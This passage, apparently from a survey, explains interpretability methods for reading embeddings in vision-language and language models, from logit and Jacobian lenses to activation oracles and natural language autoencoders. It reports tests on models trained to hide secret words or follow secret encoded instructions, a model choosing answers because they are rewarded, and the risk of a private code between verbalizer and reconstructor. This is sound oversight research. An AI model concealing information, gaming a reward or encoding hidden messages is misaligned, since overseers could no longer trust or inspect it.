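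Isolation also runs the later layers under conditions they weren't trained for, because CLIP was trained with attention on. Chen and colleagues compared embeddings computed with and without attention and found that they mostly occupied the same regions, with the largest differences near the end of the network. Patch tokens shifted more than the class token. To compensate, the researchers added random noise to the token at each layer, repeated the calculation 100 times and averaged the results. The noise made almost no difference to the repair of typographic attacks, but it raised the success rate for turning highways into airports from 73% to 95%. Without the noise, INViTE seems to have missed or mislabeled many of the relevant tokens.

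A printed word contained in a patch token must still reach the class token to affect CLIP's answer. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found the attention heads that carry it there in the second half of the layers. In the satellite experiment, INViTE described about one token per picture as text already in layer 2. The findings could both be right, since a word can be readable from a patch long before any head moves it. *Dyslexify* (2026), the published version of the work by Hufe and colleagues, reports that a defence based on these heads needs no training and is competitive with defences that fine-tune the model.

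### The heads that read printed words

VLMs also have attention heads that transfer printed words, and *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues) shows that these heads work on much more than text. Optical character recognition (OCR), the task of transcribing text from a picture, is convenient for finding such heads because a picture of the word "bird" has only one correct transcription, whereas a picture of a bird could lead to "animal", "feathers" or "small".

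The researchers printed random English words on ImageNet pictures and asked four VLMs to transcribe them. At the position where the model was about to answer, they applied the logit lens to the output of each head separately. A head's score is the probability that its output gives to the correct word, averaged over 1,024 pictures:

score of a head = average over pictures of P(printed word | output of the head)

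High-scoring heads were mostly in late layers. Mean-ablating the top-scoring 10% of all heads (115 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B) destroyed the models' ability to transcribe words, while ablating the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage.

The same heads attend to different things when the question changes. In Qwen3-VL-2B, two of them attended to a subtitle when the model had to transcribe it, and to a cartoon mouse when the question was about the animal in the picture. When the researchers forced the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers". The researchers therefore call these heads verbalization heads.

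The verbalization heads may have developed from heads that existed before the model could process pictures. In the text-only model that Qwen3-VL-2B is built on, earlier research found 11 "filter heads", which select items from a list. Six of them are also verbalization heads. Gaze heads attend to the part of the picture that the model is describing, and about 30% of those in the two Qwen models are also verbalization heads, compared with 10% expected by chance.

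### Merging the heads into one matrix

Redirecting attention to every patch in turn would require a separate run of the model each time. To avoid this, Feucht and colleagues merged the heads into a single matrix. Each head has a matrix W_V that selects what to take from a position and a matrix W_O that writes the result to the residual stream. The verbalization lens adds up their products and applies the logit lens to the result:

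L = sum over the chosen heads of W_O · W_V

words for embedding h = logit lens of (L · h)

Multiplying h by L gives roughly the heads' combined output if all of them attended only to h. The lens simplifies the model's computation by applying heads from late layers to embeddings from any layer, and by converting the heads' output into words without the processing that would normally follow.

Even at the input to the language model, the lens returned "cloud" for a patch of clouds and "pathway" for a patch with that word on a sign. It returned "outdoors" for a patch that may be a register token. For the Qwen models, many of the words were Chinese. Some readings were specific. In a picture of a mobile phone and a landline, the lens matched "手机", a Chinese word for mobile phones, only to the mobile phone.

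The lens is much better at detecting that an object is in the picture than at showing where it is. At every layer, the highest probability for an object's name across all visual tokens almost perfectly separated pictures with the object from pictures without it. To test how well the lens locates objects, the researchers compared the patches with high probabilities to outlines of the objects. The table gives the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

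| Method | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.161 | 0.223 |
| Matrix from random heads | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Verbalization lens | 0.190 | 0.249 |

All these figures are low, and the advantage over the logit lens is small. Feucht and colleagues suggest that register tokens may be part of the reason, since they carry information about the whole picture in patches that show something else. The lens can therefore describe a patch as "clock" even if the patch doesn't show the clock.

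### Editing through the same matrix

If the heads turn an embedding into a word, running their matrix backwards should turn a word into a direction for editing embeddings. Feucht and colleagues calculated

v = L⁺ · u

where u is the unembedding vector of a word such as "ant" and L⁺ is an approximate inverse of L. They used an approximation because L hardly responds to some directions, and an exact inverse would magnify these enormously. With the exact inverse, the edits had no effect.

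To replace an ant with an iPod, they measured how far each visual token pointed in the "ant" direction, subtracted that component, and added the "iPod" direction in proportion to it. Tokens that carried no information about the ant barely changed. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod on a green plant stem, with a "glossy, reddish-brown finish" that apparently came from the ant.

The researchers repeated this with 256 ImageNet pictures and random replacement objects, and a language model graded the captions. The edits worked better than edits along the unembedding vectors and left most of the remaining description intact. But the new concept had to be several times as strong as the old one, which suggests that the embeddings contained more information about the original object than its direction captured. The researchers edited every layer at once, so the experiment doesn't show at which layer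 the model uses the concept.

Ablating the heads gives weaker evidence that the model relies on them for ordinary questions. In Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating them left answers to yes/no and counting questions unchanged and harmed other answers only slightly more than ablating random heads did.

### Decoder-as-a-Probe: replacing the language model with a matrix

The verbalization lens gives the same description of a patch whatever the researcher wants to know. With *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), by de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, a researcher can ask for a particular property, such as the colour or material of an object. The method finds a matrix that approximates how the language model converts visual tokens into an answer to one question. The derivation has five steps:

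1. Fix a question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" The language model's final embedding h, from which it predicts the answer, then depends only on the visual tokens v₁ to v_N. This relationship can be written as h = f(v₁, …, v_N).
2. Approximate f near one picture. The Jacobian Jᵢ is a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in h for a small change in visual token i. For slightly different tokens v′, f(v′) ≈ f(v) + sum over i of Jᵢ · (v′ᵢ − vᵢ).
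3. Merge the tokens. Assume that the background doesn't affect the answer and that all the object's tokens contribute equally. Only their average m then matters, so f(v′) ≈ f(v) + J · (m′ − m).
4. Average over several pictures. If b is the average output and m₀ the average of m, then h ≈ b + J · (m − m₀).
5. Multiply by the unembedding matrix. With u as the row for a given word, the word's score is u · b + u · J · (m − m₀).

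The first term of the score, the bias, is the same for every picture. It favours common words and the answers that occurred in the pictures used for the estimate. For colour questions, the bias alone made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver", and the second term was usually too weak to compensate. De Senneville and colleagues therefore set the bias to zero.

This produced words that did not answer the question, such as "taxi" for a question about a taxi's colour. The bias had kept such words out because the model hardly ever gives them as colours. So the researchers brought the bias back as a filter. They allowed only the 200 words with the highest bias scores as answers (5,000 for object names) and ranked these by the second term.

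Suppose the scores for a silver taxi are as follows:

| Word | Bias term | Picture term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 3.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| silver | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| taxi | −6 | 1.6 | −4.4 |

The sum gives "gray", and the picture term alone gives "taxi". If the filter removes "taxi" because of its low bias, the picture term gives "silver".

For attributes not used for the estimate, the method gave the same word as the full model in 14.7% of cases without the bias, 7.4% with it and 30.3% with the filter. In 51.6% of cases, the full model's answer was among the method's top five words. The approximation is useful but far from a complete account of how the model answers.

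### Accuracy for seen and unseen concepts

De Senneville and colleagues tested the method mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B, using objects from VAW. For each type of attribute, they estimated the matrix from 16 pictures for each of the four most common ("seen") concepts, such as four colours. The number of unseen concepts ranged from 10 for materials to 1,313 for object names. Every method in the comparison chose from a list of possible answers. The trained probe learned from the same number of labelled pictures and can't recognise unseen concepts.

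| Accuracy | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seen concepts* | | | | | |
| Full model | 90.0% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 90.2% | 82.3% |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Trained probe | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| Embedding lens | 51.7% | 64.5% | 41.3% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| *Unseen concepts* | | | | | |
| Full model | 72.1% | 77.4% | 63.4% | 64.6% | 28.5% |
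| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 51.2% | 65.8% | 53.9% | 42.3% | 24.3% |
| Embedding lens | 25.5% | 39.4% | 24.3% | 24.5% | 10.6% |

For unseen concepts, Decoder-as-a-Probe came much closer to the full model than the embedding lens did. The remaining gap was largest for colours and activities, at more than 20 points. It also worked less well for some other VLMs. In Ministral 3 8B, Decoder-as-a-Probe identified only 25.8% of unseen colours, while the full model identified 49.7%.

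The trained probe named seen objects more accurately than the full model, so here too the visual tokens contain information that the model doesn't turn into correct answers. A method that imitates the model isn't meant to find this extra information, so it is less suitable than a probe for showing what can be read from the tokens, but more suitable for showing what the model uses.

Some of the method's errors come from particular steps in the derivation. The full model was right about whether someone had black hair in 93.9% of cases, compared with 61.0% for the approximation. Hair covers only a few of a person's visual tokens, so averaging all of them in step 3 probably dilutes the information. The filter can't distinguish between two meanings of the same word. When asked to name orange-coloured objects other than oranges, the method answered "orange" for 20% of them, compared with 4% for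 the full model.

The wording of the question also affects the results. When de Senneville and colleagues asked "What state is this in?" to find out whether things were wet, open or empty, the model interpreted "state" geographically, and the method returned names of US states.

### Steering the answer

The same matrix can be used to change the model's answers. To make a yellow taxi pink, the researchers took the difference between the unembedding vectors of "pink" and "yellow", multiplied it by the transpose of J and added the result to the taxi's visual tokens. They counted the change as a success if the model then answered a reworded question with the target word. The table shows each method's success rate at the same steering strength. The trained probe used 256 labelled pictures per concept, and Decoder-as-a-Probe used 16.

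| Success rate | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seen targets* | | | | | |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 83.5% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 80.3% | 43.8% |
| Trained probe | 57.0% | 50.7% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Embedding lens | 6.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| *Unseen targets* | | | | | |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 25.2% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 35.1% | 20.7% |
| Embedding lens | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

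The embedding lens identified about half of the seen colours but could change almost none, so a direction that works for reading a concept may have little influence on the model. Decoder-as-a-Probe's success is less surprising than it looks, because the method calculates which direction changes the answer fastest.

The method's side effects are a better test of whether it changes a specific concept. De Senneville and colleagues adjusted each method's strength until 40% of its edits succeeded. At that level, this method's edits to a single attribute changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, compared with 16.8% for a trained probe. The edits also affected the model's answers to other questions. When the researchers removed "blurry" from a taxi that the model had described as moving because of its motion blur, the model said the taxi had stopped. Directions estimated from English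 questions also worked for Chinese questions, with a success rate of 83.0% for colours. These results make it unlikely that the method merely pushes the model towards one output word.

### Jacobian lenses at every layer

Decoder-as-a-Probe reads only the input to the language model, and each question needs its own matrix. A related method, the Jacobian lens, uses one matrix per layer for all questions. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2026 for text-only models. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives its definition as

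J = average of ∂(final-layer embedding at position t′) / ∂(embedding at this layer and position t)

words for embedding h = softmax(U · N(J · h))

where t′ is t or any later position, U is the unembedding matrix and N is the model's final rescaling step. The average covers many texts and positions, so J describes the general effect of an embedding on later outputs.

Huang and Wang (2026) extended the lens to VLMs, including the image encoder, in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*. For patches in the encoder, they calculated derivatives through the projector and the entire language model, so both parts of the VLM can be read in the same vocabulary. At first, visual embeddings from nearly every picture returned words such as "photo" and "image". Subtracting the average embedding of ordinary photographs moved the names of the pictured objects much higher in the ranking.

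The highest-ranked words don't fully describe an embedding, however. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to identify a Canadian flag, "Canada" ranked first and "maple" 116th just before the model answered. But when Huang and Wang rebuilt the embedding as a weighted sum of word directions, "maple" received one of the five largest weights.

Jacobian lenses also bear on the dispute about when visual tokens acquire a meaning in language. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, and trained only the projector between them. In pictures of dogs on grass, the logit lens began to favour "dog" over "grass" at the dog's patches only in the middle layers, while the Jacobian lens did so in much earlier layers. In a test with six pictures of dogs and six of cats, the Jacobian lens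 could distinguish dogs from cats starting at the first layer, but the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50.

Adding the lens's "cat" direction to the visual tokens for a dog made "cat" score higher than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Three other directions, including the unembedding vector for "cat", changed the answer in at most one. The same procedure had almost no effect in three smaller models based on Qwen3, even though they answered questions about the same pictures correctly. The Jacobian lens also worked poorly for reading their visual tokens. Whether visual tokens can be read early may therefore depend on the model, but with so few pictures and models, it is hard to say why.

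Lee, O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the encoder and projector already produce concepts and that GLM only translates them into words. The Jacobian lens supports the first half of this claim. Since J is a fixed matrix, it can separate dogs from cats only if their embeddings already differ along some direction. But J also summarises all the later layers, any of which could link that direction to the word "dog".

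A concept's absence from the readout is weak evidence too, because the average favours some kinds of information over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the lens preferentially finds "coherent" features, roughly those that influence later layers strongly and similarly across inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) finds that the lens mainly reflects what the model will output soon. A detail that matters only for an unusual question could easily disappear in the average.

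### A token, a set of heads or a direction

For a photograph of a clock tower, these methods could all return "clock" but would locate it differently. INViTE assigns the word to one token at one layer of the image encoder. The verbalization lens also describes one token at a time, and it identifies a set of heads that can turn visual tokens into words. Because it merges about a tenth of all heads, it can't show which head handles clocks. Decoder-as-a-Probe identifies a direction at the language model's input that leads to the answer "clock" for a given question, but it doesn't show which layers or heads convert that direction into the answer.

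The question also affects the direction. When de Senneville and colleagues used a matrix estimated for one type of attribute to identify another, accuracy stayed well above chance but fell by up to 28 points for activities and object names. The location the method describes therefore depends on both the visual tokens and the question.

Words obtained through later weights are especially hard to interpret when they state a fact that isn't visible in the picture. If Decoder-as-a-Probe returned the first part of the architect's name for the question "Who designed this tower?", the link between the tower and the architect could still be stored in an MLP of the language model. The derivatives pass through that MLP, so the name would appear to come from the picture.

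## Descriptions written by a language model

A lens can only return descriptions that someone supplied in advance, such as the words of a vocabulary or, in LatentLens, the sentences of a corpus. A verbalizer has no fixed list. It is a language model that receives an internal embedding as part of its input and then writes a description of it or answers a question about it. (Despite its name, the verbalization lens is not a verbalizer, because it only scores vocabulary tokens.)

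Researchers developed verbalizers mainly for text-only language models, and most of the evidence on how accurate verbalizers are comes from those models. Work on images is newer, and there is much less of it.

### Inserting an embedding into a prompt

A language model can describe embeddings without any extra training. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, started from the fact that a chat model can summarise a passage in its prompt, and they put an embedding where the passage would be:

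1. Run the model on a text and save the embedding at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder token and a request to summarise the message at that point.
3. Run the same model on the second prompt, and overwrite the placeholder's embedding at an early layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing. The continuation is the description.

Chen and colleagues used LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, repeated the placeholder five times and overwrote it at layer 3. An embedding from layer 40 can make sense at layer 3 only if the layers partly share a format. They expected them to because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream.

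Language models tend to keep writing, so part of a description may have nothing to do with the embedding. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the embedding might contain only "Mount Everest". SelfIE therefore gives each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word | earlier words, embedding inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no embedding inserted)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the embedding and 0.02 without it, so its score is 0.88. If "attraction" has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.75, its score is 0.05, which means the model predicts it mostly from the words before it. A high score shows that a word depends on the embedding, but the model may still have added the word by association.

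The researchers tested the descriptions on short texts about a game world in which objects change state. They took the embedding of an object's last mention and asked the model to choose between two states. The model chose correctly in 60% to 80% of the 3,400 examples, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) describes a general framework for this kind of method. The researcher chooses the second prompt, the position and layer at which to insert the embedding, the model that runs the prompt, and any transformation to apply to the embedding first. The logit lens is a special case that inserts the unchanged embedding at the last layer.

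The second prompt determines what the researcher learns. The prompt "The capital of X is", with the embedding in place of X, tests whether a country's capital can be extracted from the embedding. "Tell me facts about X" tests whether the model has identified what a name refers to. Patchscopes, which used no training data, significantly outperformed probes on six of twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge and did about as well on five others.

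As with INViTE, later layers can still add information after the embedding is isolated from its original context, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out. If the model completes "The capital of X is" with "Paris", the embedding may have contained only "France".

### Training a model to answer questions about embeddings

A language model never meets an embedding from its own middle layers as input during normal training. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a verbalizer for the purpose in 2024, and called the task of answering questions about embeddings LatentQA. Their training data consisted of artificial conversations in which hidden instructions told a chat model how to behave, for example to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer received the chat model's embeddings and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The instructions supplied the right answer. Training minimised the usual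 loss for language models:

loss = − sum over the words of the answer of log P(word | embeddings, question, earlier words)

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on more varied tasks in the hope that they would learn to answer almost any question. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model (the model whose embeddings it describes) with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, one placeholder for each embedding and a question. At each placeholder, the program changes the oracle's own embedding h by adding the target's embedding v, rescaled to the length of h:

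new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). Only the direction of v matters, because v is rescaled to the length of h. Karvonen and colleagues add v to h because replacing h with v made the embeddings grow excessively during training.

The oracle's training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA's questions about hidden instructions, and others were yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the third kind, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after the embeddings it received. This task needs no human labels, so any text can provide examples. The embeddings came from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model.

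In the most informative tests, the oracle had to uncover information hidden in a target model. For one test, researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a word such as "moon" without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the prompts, and the oracle had never trained on embeddings from these versions. It identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On another test, where models followed secret encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method.

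### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and activation oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything that an embedding contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this requirement at Anthropic by checking whether a second model can rebuild the embedding from the description. The verbalizer turns an embedding h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an embedding R(z). Training the two together minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

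loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor can be trained on this loss directly. Gradients don't pass through the sampling step that produces the verbalizer's words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning, using −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward for each description.

To express the quality of the reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained:

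fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean embedding‖²)

The fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the mean embedding, and 1 if it reproduces every embedding exactly. For example, if the loss is 0.2 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.8, the fraction is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Both models start as copies of the target, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose embedding it rebuilds. The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the texts behind the embeddings. This brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

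The loss does not require z to mean what it appears to mean. The two models could have learned a private code, for instance by encoding information in the order of the paragraphs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, paraphrased them or translated them into French, the variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

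Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description of the embedding at the line break suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the scaled difference between the results to the embedding. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the description, since changing it had the expected effect on the output. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector could simply have made that word more likely.

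A second experiment rules this out in another case. The model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would be rewarded, and it almost always chose an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, even though the edit did not mention any particular answer.

### A map of layers and positions

Each description applies to one embedding or a short series of them. Repeating the request at every layer and position produces a map of where the information becomes readable. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did this across layers for the last token of "Alexander the Great". The descriptions referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The model apparently combines "Great" with the preceding words over several layers. The same procedure could be used to find the layer at which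 a clock tower's name starts to refer to that particular tower.

An autoencoder reads only the layer it was trained on, so it can show at which positions in the text knowledge appears, but not in which layers. Mapping positions still helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would answer in long before it wrote anything in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian example, mentions of Russian began before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

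The shape of a map depends on the verbalizer as well as on the target model. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on the same task. Each method received the embedding of the last token in a text of up to 64 tokens and had to answer one question about the text's general meaning and one about a detail. The table shows the average score and the layer at which each method did best.

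| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Best layer | Mistral-Small-24B | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 3% | 21 | 2% | 4 |
| SelfIE | 12% | 27 | 4% | 19 |
| Activation oracle | 42% | 27 | 50% | 19 |
| LatentQA | 48% | 27 | 52% | 39 |

The trained verbalizers did far better than the untrained ones. For Mistral, the activation oracle and LatentQA scored almost the same overall, but their best layers were 20 layers apart. A researcher who used only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion about where the model represents the meaning of a text.

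A single oracle's accuracy can also differ greatly between layers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) found that an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B identified secret words in 41% of cases from embeddings three quarters of the way through the model, but in only 6% from embeddings halfway through. It had been trained on embeddings from both depths. The halfway embeddings may represent the word less clearly, or the oracle may be worse at reading them.

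### The target's knowledge or the verbalizer's?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. If its description of a clock tower's embedding names the architect, the name could have come from the target model, or the verbalizer may have recognised the tower and supplied the name itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem, defining privileged information as information available only from inside the target model and not from its input.

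Li and colleagues began with a test that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. The target model processes a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name something related to it, such as its currency. They added a baseline that received the text and the question but no embeddings. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

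| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LatentQA verbalizer | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question, no embeddings | 64% | 68% |

The verbalizers did not see the text, so they must have got at least the subject from the embeddings. But the test can't show that they got the currency from the embeddings too. To see whether the text alone was enough, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the embeddings at layer 15. A standard Llama model that received only the reconstruction answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer. The embeddings therefore preserve the text well enough for a verbalizer to recover the subject and answer from memory.

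The next experiment separated the two sources of knowledge. Li and colleagues trained the target models, but not the verbalizers, on biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's country and favourite food. In the first version of the data, the facts fitted the people's names, and the LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, which it could do by guessing from the name. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The third version used invented facts, such as countries that don't exist, and every verbalizer scored 0% on every question, even though the target models had learned these facts and could state them.

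They also taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. A faithful verbalizer should then fail, since the target's embeddings don't contain these facts. Instead, the LatentQA verbalizer gave answers that matched the invented facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but the higher figures are hard to explain by guessing.

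When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's embeddings, it answered at most 20% of the questions correctly for any kind of fact. Using a verbalizer from a different model family may therefore be a poor way to tell the two sources apart.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply to every result. In the secret-word tests, the word wasn't in the text and the oracle had no other information that it was the secret, so correct answers must have drawn on the embeddings. The difference may be that "moon" is an ordinary word the oracle had already learned, while it had learned nothing about an invented country. A verbalizer may be able to identify things it has already learned in an embedding, but not report a fact that is entirely new to it. Even for real people and places, an answer could come from the verbalizer's own weights rather than the embedding.

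### Invented details, blind spots and confidence

Verbalizers also make false claims about the target model's input text, and these are easy to check. In one example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Such descriptions usually get the theme right but the details wrong. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Training did not reduce the overall rate of false claims.

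A claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also damages the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. An autoencoder's descriptions tend to be right about general claims such as "a historic building" but to include invented details such as the name of the building's architect, which is discouraging for locating facts.

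Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. Experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in the descriptions used to prepare them. For one, Claude wrote false statements about each text, as instructed. After reinforcement learning, this autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims were plausible, and that share had fallen from 21% during reinforcement learning. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be most of the information the reconstructor needs. Qwen2.5-7B is small, and these autoencoders were much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the result may not hold for larger models.

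An oracle can also fail to report a concept because of its own training. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on embeddings from models that were hiding a word. They might have expected an oracle trained on the "moon" model to become an expert at finding "moon". Instead, it became worse at it:

| Oracle trained on | Exact word found | Word or close associate found |
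|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the word game. The effect was smaller for models that refused to talk about their secret. Probes could still decode the hidden word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore poor evidence that the embedding lacks it. The oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example and so never helped to distinguish one answer from another.

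Readers can't tell from the answers alone how reliable they are. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, which named the secret word in 17% to 65% of cases. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. For Qwen3.6-27B, the average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of examples, the oracle gave 100% for both a right and a wrong answer.

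Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In the same pair, the right answer came up in 75% of the samples and the wrong one in 10%. The most accurate method was to give the oracle a list of the 20 possible words and compare their probabilities. This more than doubled the share of correct answers for one oracle, but it requires knowing the candidates, and verbalizers are attractive mainly because they don't need a list.

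### Attempts to make descriptions more reliable

Separating reading from answering can make errors easier to find. Zhao and colleagues train one model to reconstruct the original text from an embedding without knowing the question. A second model answers the question from the reconstructed text alone, so a person can read that text to see what the answer is based on. To improve the reconstructions, the researchers generate eight versions of each and train the first model to prefer those that lead to correct answers and contain the right names and numbers.

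For Llama-3.1-8B, this training raised the average score to 62%, from 49% for the best earlier verbalizer. However, more than a third of the reconstructions became very repetitive, compared with 1.5% before the training. The same language model provided the rewards and judged the final answers, which may have inflated the scores. The method reduces invented details but doesn't resolve the objection from Li and colleagues. It is meant to recover the input text, so its reconstructions leave out any knowledge stored in the target model beyond that text.

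Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, uses a language model only to suggest phrases. It then runs each phrase through the target model to obtain a vector and compares this vector with the embedding, so a phrase can't score highly just because a language model is likely to write it. On sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it, the right phrase was among the top ten in 37% or 55% of cases, depending on the lens that supplied the first clues. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, this rose to between 80% and 99%, so most failures happened because the language model had not suggested the phrase. Swapping one concept's vector for another's also shifted the target model's answers in the expected direction, which is better evidence that the model uses these vectors than a description alone.

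### Captions for the layers of an image encoder

The same ideas can apply to pictures, because the language model inside a VLM already turns visual embeddings into text. In *Visual Latent Captioning*, Haghighat, Metzler and colleagues (2025) took the embeddings from each layer of a VLM's image encoder and had the VLM's text decoder caption them. A separate language model then sorted the captions by whether they mentioned objects, colours or actions.

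Captions from early layers described simple visual properties, and those from later layers described whole scenes with several objects. Actions first appeared at layer 18, in generic terms that became more specific in later layers. For a photograph of a clock tower, the captions might show the layer at which the description changes from stone and a round shape to a clock.

But the decoder was trained on the encoder's normal output, not its early layers, so a concept that seems to be missing from an early layer may be present in a format that the decoder can't interpret. The logit lens has the same limitation.

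A trained verbalizer, a model that learns to describe embeddings in words, could reduce the problem. *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) is an early example for images. It trained a small transformer to translate image features from different layers of a vision model into language. *One Patch to Caption Them All* presents a method for captioning single patches, or any group of them, without training on labelled regions. The method worked best with image encoders such as DINO, whose embeddings are informative at every patch. However, it is designed to produce good captions, and a good caption of a patch may not show what a particular VLM represents there.

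Little published work covers verbalizers trained on the visual tokens inside a VLM's language model. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders were trained on text embeddings, so their accuracy may not carry over to image patches. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) describe the use of such open-ended methods on vision models as largely unexplored. Their own oracle, from November 2026, interprets the activations of a model that generates images.

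### An oracle for a diffusion model

The picture a diffusion model is making stays hard to make out for most of the steps in which the model removes noise. Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to answer questions about the finished picture from the diffusion model's embeddings at an intermediate step. The diffusion model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 24 transformer layers and used 28 steps per picture.

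At each layer, the diffusion model has 1,024 patch embeddings in a 32-by-32 grid. Giving the oracle all of them would be slow, and choosing a few would leave out parts of the picture. A small convolutional network therefore combines neighbouring patches into an 8-by-8 grid and converts the results to the format of Llama's word embeddings. These 64 vectors replace 64 placeholders in a prompt that ends with the question. The researchers trained a separate oracle for each of steps 6, 13 and 21, and each oracle takes embeddings from layers 8, 14 and 20.

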